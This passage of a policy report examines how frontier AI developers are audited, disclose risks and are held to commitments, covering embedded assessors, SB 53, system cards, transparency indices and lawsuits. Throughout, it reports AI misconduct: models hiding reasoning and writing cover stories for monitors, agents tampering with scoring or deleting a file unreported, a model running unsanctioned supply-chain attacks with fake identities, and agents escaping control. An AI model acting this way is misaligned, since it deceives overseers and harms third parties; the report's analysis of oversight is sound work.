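Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff who take part. OpenAI also decides on requests for more access, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce may not publish results about internal models. This is the most important restriction, because an unreleased research model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could not tell the public, but it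 could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the full report.

Goodfire's work could make training safer without telling outsiders much about OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. An assessor that OpenAI might buy has a conflict of interest even if it never accepts an offer.

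OpenAI says the four agreements fulfill its promises under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but argues the agreements fall short of Altman's earlier pledge. Transluce likewise says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, so the current terms may change.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison describes METR's access better than its authority, because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas Anthropic invited METR and, as Gyges points out, can withdraw the invitation. METR has already published a critical review of an Anthropic risk report, which is evidence that it will disagree with the company. But neither that review nor the embedded arrangement gives METR any power to stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*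 (2026) warns that embedded work may achieve little if the findings do not influence the company's decisions.

### The supply and oversight of auditors

There are probably too few qualified auditors for regular, thorough audits of every large developer. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and the embedded teams whose size is public have only six people each. If each of the six companies in the Accord needed a permanent team of 20 to cover its models, security and management, they would need 120 specialists in total. Many of the best candidates already work for developers, which can usually pay more than a non-profit.

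Large accounting and consulting firms have more staff and more experience of checking records than specialist labs, but most know less about testing frontier models. Mixed teams could help, and the Illinois act allows an auditor to hire outside experts. Anthropic is already working with METR, the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Consultancies that also sell advice to developers may face the same conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had at Enron.

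A public body could inspect the auditors. The United States created one for company audits in 2002, after Enron collapsed, and gave it power to examine audit files and punish poor work. A similar body for AI could set rules on conflicts of interest, repeat parts of audits and investigate complaints. With so few frontier developers, it could review every audit instead of a sample. It would also need to hire experts from the same small pool as the auditors and have access to the same secrets.

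California's agency will have some of these powers. It can suspend verification organisations and remove auditors from the registry, but the two laws do not require it to repeat audits, so it may depend on public complaints and auditors' reports about themselves. The public will rarely see enough of an audit to spot a problem.

### Government inspectors and insurers

Government inspectors would solve the problem of payment most directly, because the company could not choose or dismiss them. They could have a legal right to see records and use classified intelligence about attackers. Fees from all developers could cover the cost. But governments struggle to match the salaries of AI companies, and inspectors may later want to work for the companies they inspect. Political pressure is another danger. After officials forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, a developer might reasonably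 fear that a government would use an inspector's report against a company it disliked. Fixed terms for the inspection agency's leaders and a right of appeal to the courts would reduce this risk.

Insurers could pay for audits instead. An insurer that must cover a developer's losses wants to know how large the risk is, so it has a reason to hire a strict auditor and to charge careless companies more. However, an insurer that would pay out at most $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether a disaster costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Insurers also set prices from records of past losses, which hardly exist for catastrophic AI accidents. They are therefore better placed to fund audits for ordinary cyberattacks and data theft than for the rare disasters that matter most for frontier models. Audits for those disasters need funding that neither the developer nor its insurer controls.

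## Reporting capabilities and risks to the public

Customers, journalists and most researchers will never see a developer's internal records, so they depend on what it publishes. California built SB 53 largely on such disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the dilemma behind the law: acting early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore requires companies to produce evidence that can guide later rules. It lets developers design their own safety practices and relies on government bodies to verify their claims about those practices.

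### Four kinds of document

Developers produce four kinds of report: frontier AI frameworks, system cards, periodic risk reports and confidential reports to regulators. In a periodic risk report, the company makes its overall argument about danger at a given date, and it can include models that nobody outside the company has used. In a confidential report, the developer tells a regulator about an incident or risks from internal use. The 2023 commitments, the state laws and the EU Code each require a different mix of the four.

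| | Framework | Report on each model | Confidential report | What the public may not see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | None | For each significant new public release; no deadline | None | Dangerous-capability tests that would be irresponsible to disclose |
| California and Illinois | Reviewed yearly; material changes published within 30 days (Illinois from 2028) | Before or at deployment | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months; critical safety incidents | Trade secrets and details that could harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
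| EU Code | Full version to the AI Office | Full version to the AI Office | Serious incidents | Everything but a summary, which signatories publish only where it helps people assess or reduce risk |

New York's amended law will follow California's approach from January 2027. None of these arrangements requires a periodic public risk report, though Anthropic publishes one.

The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a company to describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, weight security and internal use. The law sets no minimum standard for most of them. Ziosi notes that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. The 30-day rule also leaves a gap, because a company could apparently relax a threshold, release a model under the new one and publish its justification a few weeks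 later.

For each new model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and anything else it did to follow its framework. The Illinois General Assembly also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format, which would let researchers compare many reports automatically. The companies that made commitments at the White House promised to discuss societal risks such as unfairness and bias in their reports, which the state laws do not require.

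In California and Illinois, a developer that redacts a published document must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the original for five years. Both states also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. These rules do little about omissions, because the laws require only summaries. A company can leave out the size of a test without redacting anything, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

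### What a capability result should contain

A reader can do little with a bare score. To judge whether a model has a dangerous ability, the reader needs to know:

- the exact model version, and how it differs from the one that customers use;
- which safeguards the testers left on;
- the elicitation effort, including tools, attempts and computing budget;
- the number of questions or runs, including any that the testers abandoned, and the margin of error;
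- how well people do on the same test, and how skilled those people were;
- the threshold, and when the company set it;
- the result, with refusals counted separately;
- who ran the test and who checked it.

GPT-6 Astra's score on the VCT virology test, from the system card OpenAI published in September 2026, does well on several of these items. Astra scored 56% against a threshold of 31%, which OpenAI based on the scores of 36 human experts. If OpenAI asked each of the test's 322 questions once, the 95% margin of error is

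1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 322) ≈ 0.054, or about five percentage points.

Chance therefore cannot explain a 25-point lead over the threshold. The model version and elicitation effort also matter less than usual, because further effort could only add to an ability the model has already shown. The safeguards still matter for determining what ordinary customers can obtain.

All three items matter much more when a score falls below the threshold. Astra scored below it on OpenAI's test of hands-on biological knowledge, where it lost many of its points by refusing to answer.

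The virology score is weakest on independent checking, because OpenAI tested its own model. A high score could also partly reflect training data that contained the questions or close copies of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that no company adequately disclosed such overlap, so this overlap belongs on the list too.

The UK institute's cyber test shows why a report should count abandoned runs. GPT-6 Astra solved all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped a twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Given that explanation, readers know the testers did not drop a failed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved all 12 of its runs, but even that result leaves some uncertainty, because a model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of solving 12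 in a row.

### How much companies disclose

Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of transparency, with 34 on the resources used to build a model (such as data and computing), 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports and gathered the information themselves for the six that did not, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. The average score was about 41 out of 100.

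| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Lowest | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 58 in 2024, but much of the fall since then may be because the researchers rewrote many indicators for 2025 and added companies that scored badly. Changes in rank are somewhat better evidence. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI came first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. Some companies stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but none of these in 2025.

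Companies most often left out information about their training data, their computing power, how people used their models and the effects of that use. They were more willing to publish test results, but usually without enough detail about their methods for an outsider to repeat the tests. Only some let outside evaluators assess their models before release.

A high score on the index is a poor guide to how well a company reports catastrophic risk. Only ten indicators belong to the two groups covering a model's risks and the measures against them, so a company can gain more points by describing its data than by explaining a dangerous result. IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may give it more reason to document its models than a company that sells to consumers. Companies that prepared their own reports also scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures the effort they put into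 taking part. The index appeared in December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has improved reporting.

### Late, thin and selective reports

A system card is most useful before people start to rely on the model. In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing its model card, saying the release was experimental. The following month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider it a frontier model. SB 53 now requires a report before or at deployment, even for a release labeled "experimental". However, a company could try to fit a large public preview into the law's exception for outside testing.

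Frequent updates create a different problem. OpenAI published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, for GPT-5.6 in July, for GPT-6 Astra in September and for GPT-6.2 in November. A company on such a schedule has good reason to write less each time and refer readers to the last model's tests. That is reasonable only if the company shows, rather than just asserts, that the new model performs like the last one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two models, Astra and Sol, so readers have to check which of them each result describes, but its change log makes later edits easier to spot.

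Companies can also choose the tests that suit them. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to compare the models that four developers had released within about a week. They found that companies often test different things, and even when two report the same benchmark, they may use different versions, tools or settings. Models also score so close to the maximum on several well-known tests that small differences mean little. A published framework limits a company's freedom to pick favorable tests, because it commits the company to certain assessments before anyone knows the results.

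That only works if the system card reports the assessments the framework promised. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53. It said it would assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found no such tiers for GPT-5.6, its preview or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which, the Midas Project points out, has no category for loss of control. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

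The Astra card contains a good deal of evidence about loss of control, such as the replayed coding tasks. Because the tiers are missing, however, readers don't know the company's overall judgment of this evidence and cannot tell which of the promised safeguards should apply.

### Models that stay inside the company

Almost all of these public reports depend on a model being released. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. More than two dozen sources told Mills that the models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. The most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed that these models could be safely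 released.

The sources are anonymous, and some may hope to influence a debate inside their companies. But public events support the central claim that much stronger models exist. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage in the Hugging Face attack. Neither company denies the claim in the replies that Mills quotes. The claims about control are harder to check because the evidence comes from tests that outsiders have not seen.

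If the reports are right, someone who had read every system card by late November would have known little about the most dangerous models in existence. The GPT-6.2 card has a section on internal deployment, but it covers the two models OpenAI was releasing. The Foundation Model Transparency Index doesn't capture this gap either, because it scores each company's flagship model. Its closest indicator covers whether the company has published a roadmap of upcoming models or products.

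California officials may know more from the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, but the law does not specify what a summary must contain. A model that staff start using in January and customers receive in July could appear in two of these summaries before its first public report.

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop releasing frontier models and keep them for internal use. Under present rules, the companies would then no longer have to report publicly on those models. A company might sell a model's results, such as designs or proofs, without giving customers access to the model, and so arguably never "deploy" it under SB 53. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

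Lawmakers could require a short public report once a company uses a model extensively in-house, instead of waiting for its release. The report might state that the model exists, which capability thresholds it has reached, roughly how many people and automated agents can use it, and whether it has escaped any controls. Rivals would learn something about the company's progress but little about how to build the model, and officials and the public would no longer depend on leaks.

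### Checking a company's account against outside tests

Campsie and colleagues note that OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model". The claim is too general to test directly, but outsiders have measured parts of it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, publishes results from 17 benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark runs agents through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

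| Model | Runs with cheating | Attacks that broke biological safeguards | Attacks that broke chemical safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 6.2% | 5.7% |

GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models tested, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Gray Swan applies the same tests to every model, so its figures can be compared across companies, unlike those in the companies' own cards. A single safety ranking would hide how much the gap between models varies by test. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, but its biological safeguards failed only about twice as often.

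The cheating rate is an average across the 25 scenarios, so a low rate can hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8%. A developer deploying agents for work like that scenario would need to know the 20% figure. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers cannot train on them, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a scenario resembles real work or whether the scoring is fair.

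Another outside test had less favourable results. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the UK institute tested it in simulated cyber evaluations with the filters against unauthorised attacks turned off. Astra attacked unauthorised targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did, and created fake identities to deceive software developers (AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026)). However, when OpenAI replayed employees' coding tasks, Astra produced far fewer serious flags than Sol.

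The three results are consistent with one another. OpenAI replayed everyday programming, the UK institute simulated hacking tests without some safeguards, and Gray Swan tested ordinary tasks on GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model. Together they suggest that the Astra models behave well in routine work, but that GPT-6 Astra was more dangerous than its predecessors in settings like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. "Most aligned" is a poor summary of these results. The institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release but published its findings on 28 September, after customers had been using the model for weeks.

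### How much detail is safe to publish

Detailed reports can help attackers by giving away a jailbreak's wording or explaining how a model got past a laboratory's screening. Even a score can help a state decide which company's weights to steal. Competitors could learn from the tools and training methods that brought out a model's best performance. If only one company publishes its bad results, it may also lose customers to a rival that has the same problem but discloses less.

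Withholding the same material causes harms that are easier to overlook. Without the sample size and test conditions, outsiders cannot tell whether a model did well because it is safe or because the test was weak. Other developers may repeat a mistake they would have learned about from a fuller report. Legislators also lose the evidence that SB 53 was meant to give them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That argument depends on reports containing enough information to act on.

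Publishing most items on the checklist carries little risk. A would-be bioterrorist gains almost nothing from learning that OpenAI asked 322 questions, that the safeguards were off, or that 36 experts took the same test. The elicitation method is more sensitive, but a company can report the hours and computing budget without publishing the prompts. The dangerous parts are mostly the questions, the model's answers and the methods that defeated a safeguard. Companies can show these to an auditor or a government institute and publish the reviewer's conclusion. Safety is therefore a weak reason for omitting the basic facts about a test from a system card.

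Competition is a better explanation for some omissions, especially those about data, computing and unreleased models. Legal risk may be another. SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a company can avoid the kind of complaint the Midas Project made by promising only to "consider" the risk instead of promising a tier for every model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Forlini that it is "totally up to them to choose what the rules are". If regulators penalise broken promises but never object to vague ones, companies will learn to publish less. A minimum list of contents for every capability result would remove much of that advantage, because companies could no longer protect themselves by omitting details.

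## Checking whether companies have kept their commitments

To check whether a company has kept a promise, an outsider turns the promise into a question with an observable answer, gathers public evidence and grades it by criteria that apply to every company. If the grade is low, the outsider still has to work out whether the company failed to act or acted but didn't publish evidence of it.

### Turning a promise into a score

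*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a phrase in the original document. For example, the companies had promised to include AI systems in their bug bounty programmes. Salesforce cited its programme as evidence, but the researchers gave it no point because it had not specified that the programme covered its AI systems.

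Other promises were too vague to score as easily. The companies had agreed to "empower" their trust and safety teams, which could mean anything from hiring staff to letting the teams stop a launch. The researchers gave the point if a company named such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority, though a stricter standard would also have been reasonable. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole group discussed and settled the rest.

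The researchers used only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024, and ignored leaks and press reports. This is fair in one way, because each company controls its own score, but a breach uncovered by a journalist would not count against the company.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It rarely proves that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. The commitment to public reporting is an exception, because a missing report is itself a failure. The average score of 64% on that commitment is therefore a fairly direct measure of compliance. On weight security, the companies scored 11 of a possible 48 points (23%) in the detailed results, but they could have had anywhere from 11 to 48 of the measures in place. A scorecard with separate labels for "kept", "broken" and "no public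 evidence" would distinguish broken promises from missing evidence.

### How the White House signatories scored

The 16 companies averaged 53%, and their scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The table compares six companies' scores with their grades in a later rating, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

| Company | All commitments | Red teaming | Weight security | Third-party reporting | AI Safety Index, July 2026 |
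|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 67% | 100% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 67% | 100% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 33% | 50% | C (Google DeepMind) |
| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 67% | 100% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 33% | 50% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 0% | 50% | D+ |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 23% | 34% | – |

These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74%. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Weight security is the lowest-scoring commitment by either of the averages Wang and colleagues give, which are 17% in their summary and 23% in their detailed results. The averages differ because they count Palantir as 0% in the summary and 100% in the detailed results.

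The red-teaming average looks surprisingly low for a measure that almost every expert supported in 2023. Seven companies showed that they did internal red teaming and eight showed that they used outsiders, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had covered every kind of risk on the White House's list. "Third-party reporting" here means paying outsiders to report flaws, so the 34% does not measure independent audits, which the companies had not promised.

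The overall average is also somewhat inflated by four questions about marking AI-generated audio and images. The companies averaged 92% on these, partly because those that made no models that generate audio or images received full marks. Without these questions, the average falls to about 47%.

### Where the ratings disagree

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts gave letter grades based on absolute standards, and the indicators had no fixed weights. Anthropic came first with a C+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

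Meta's results show how much the assessment method matters. It satisfied two-thirds of the White House questions but received a D+ from the experts. Wang and colleagues gave credit for meeting what they considered a minimum standard, even when a company's other conduct counted against it. The experts judged quality and objected that Meta did not disclose its thresholds or give its board power over deployment. The two sets of evidence are also seventeen months apart. IBM scored 95 out of 100 in the 2025 transparency index but only 53% on the White House commitments, because a company can document its data thoroughly without doing any red teaming that outsiders can see.

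Experts can give less credit for weak evidence that a yes-or-no question would accept, but their judgments are harder to reproduce. The reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked, and their individual grades are confidential. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on the issues it grades. Of the ten indicators for information sharing, one is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute organised. A company could refuse both and still be open about its risks.

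The findings also depend on which models the index selects. It found that no company had run human uplift trials on the selected flagship models, although Anthropic had published one on Claude Mythos Preview in April.

Testing the models themselves avoids relying on company documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in one such comparison, published in December. But behavioural tests can't show whether a company protects its weights or warns the government about a danger, so checking whether it kept its commitments requires both tests and company documents.

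### Whether secrecy makes low scores misleading

A company might have excellent security and say nothing about it. Wang and colleagues accept that fully disclosing how a company protects its weights could weaken that protection. The Future of Life Institute does not grade weight security because companies disclose too little about it.

Companies have good reason to keep the design of an access system secret, but little security reason to hide that they have one. An attacker learns almost nothing from hearing that a company has an insider-threat programme, since any competent attacker would already assume so. Each of the three questions on weight security was met by at least one company, so some disclosure was evidently possible. Some of the zero scores are more innocent, because several signatories mostly did not develop models and had few weights to protect.

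High scores can also be misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 67% for describing their security measures, yet reviews reported in December 2026 placed both at or just below the level that should stop criminal syndicates. The scores were based on what the companies had described, and checking whether the measures work requires an auditor with access to the systems.

### Promises that companies rewrote

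A scorer should keep a dated copy of every framework, because companies revise them. The most important recent changes are to pledges that a company would pause on its own if a model approached a dangerous limit. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped theirs.

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its frontier AI framework, Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has let the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, and to announce any adjustment publicly. The index's reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments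 and that Meta had also retreated.

Some of the companies justified the changes by arguing that if a careful company stops, less careful competitors may go on to build the same dangerous technology. The reviewers replied that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

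The companies' argument has some force, since a pause by one developer would not stop the others. But Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have each said they would support a pause only if several leading companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped together under verifiable terms. None has defined what would trigger or end the pause. A conditional promise is also much harder to check. Under the old wording, an outsider needed to know whether a model had crossed the limit and whether the company had carried on. Now the outsider also needs to know how good the competitors' safeguards are and what the company concluded about them.

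A company can also change the effect of a promise by reinterpreting it. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, as it had explained in the safety report published with the model.

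OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but it published the clarification when it needed the narrower meaning to justify a release. The Midas Project argued that the company should have settled the question beforehand. A fair scorer would mark this promise as disputed. A company that finds an ambiguity in its framework could avoid such a dispute by amending the text before its next model is ready.

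### Who can enforce a promise

A voluntary promise can become enforceable in two ways. A law such as SB 53 can require a company to follow its own framework, or a prosecutor can argue that the company deceived the public by describing safeguards it did not have.

| Legal route | Who can act | What they can seek | Use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Attorney General only | Up to $1 million per violation | A watchdog has publicly alleged breaches |
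| New York and Illinois laws | Attorneys General | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher; restriction or recall of a model | Powers began in August 2026 |
| US consumer protection law | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Orders to stop unfair or deceptive practices | Subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI |
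| California's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney General and some private plaintiffs | Court orders; for the state, also $2,500 per violation | Suits by the state and by advocacy groups |

SB 53's penalties also apply to false and misleading statements, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Before passing the bill, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added an exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements, according to the California State Assembly. The exemption protects a company that makes an honest mistake about a new technology, but the state may have to prove what the company knew as a result.

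Checking whether companies have kept their commitments takes technical staff. In late 2025, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

The FTC began an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic in summer 2026. The inquiry became public on 30 September, when *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) linked it to scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents. Two weeks later, the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It is seeking documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The subpoenas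 are not accusations that either company broke the law.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta served OpenAI with his own subpoena on 30 September while investigating the Hugging Face attack. He sued on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers harm to rights that a community shares.

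California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also alleges that the company misled the public by assuring it that such tests were run under strict control and constant oversight. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of those incidents.

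OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports published since the Hugging Face hack, and said OpenAI would keep working with the Attorney General's office (Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

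No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI's own report supports part of the state's account by showing that staff saw forbidden internet access weeks before the attack. That is evidence of poor oversight, but it does not by itself show deception. The gap between 80 incidents and 27 matters to the deception claim only if OpenAI's public statements gave a false picture of how often it lost control. Pusateri's reply is a reasonable objection to singling out one company, but it doesn't address the charge that OpenAI's assurances were untrue.

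The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return improperly obtained money and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend almost entirely on how the court counted violations. If it counted 53 undisclosed incidents once each, the penalty would be

53 × $2,500 × 2 = $265,000.

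If it found that false statements had reached a million customers and counted each customer, the penalty would be $5 billion.

Four advocacy groups sued four days before the state did. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Citing press reports, the groups allege that AI agents acting without human control gained access to an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. Only the Attorney General can sue under SB 53, but the older Unfair Competition Law would let the groups bring their case if the court accepts that they are entitled to use it.

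### Whether penalties can change behaviour

A $1 million fine is tiny for a leading developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much every 26 minutes. Suppose keeping a promise would delay a new model by two weeks and cost the company 5% of its sales in that time, or about $38 million. A company that cared only about money would break the promise even if it were certain to pay the fine. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of revenue, would be $600 million for the same company, enough to deter the breach if the chance of paying it were above about 6%.

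Large fines don't always work either. In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion for breaking an earlier order on privacy, and the company's share price rose on news of the settlement, apparently because investors had feared something worse. A company that expects a new model to put it permanently ahead of its rivals might be willing to pay even more.

Defenders of modest penalties reply that the fine is the smallest part of the harm to a company. An enforcement case also takes up executives' time, brings bad publicity, helps other people sue and may lose the company contracts. It uncovers information too. If California's account is right, its investigators learned of more than 50 incidents that OpenAI had not made public and that no outside scorer could have found in the company's documents. A regulator with subpoena power can establish whether a company failed to act or failed to disclose,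 and that information may be worth more than the penalty.

Reputation is a weaker incentive than this argument assumes. It works best when customers can move to a more careful supplier, but the four highest-graded companies in the AI Safety Index all retreated from their pause pledges, so a business that objected would have had to choose a company with a lower grade. The companies presumably expected the criticism to harm them less than keeping the pledge would. Customers also have less reason to punish poor preparation for a catastrophe than a product that fails them every day.

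Government contracts can penalise companies for keeping limits on their models or encourage them to adopt safeguards. Anthropic forfeited a Pentagon contract after it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A government could instead encourage safeguards by making independent audits or good weight security a condition of its contracts, but this would only influence companies that wanted its business.

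Developers have responded fastest when they stood to lose the right to sell a model. In June 2026, Anthropic shut off two models for every customer to comply with a Commerce Department order, and OpenAI then delayed a broad release at the government's request. No fine in the state laws puts comparable pressure on developers. But the power to block sales is also easier to abuse than the power to fine, and a mistaken order can harm customers who did nothing wrong.

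*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up tests. The MONITOR Act would go furthest, by requiring approval before any release of an advanced model. None of the three would override stronger state laws. If one passed, fines would still be useful for late reports and missing documents, where blocking a model would be disproportionate.
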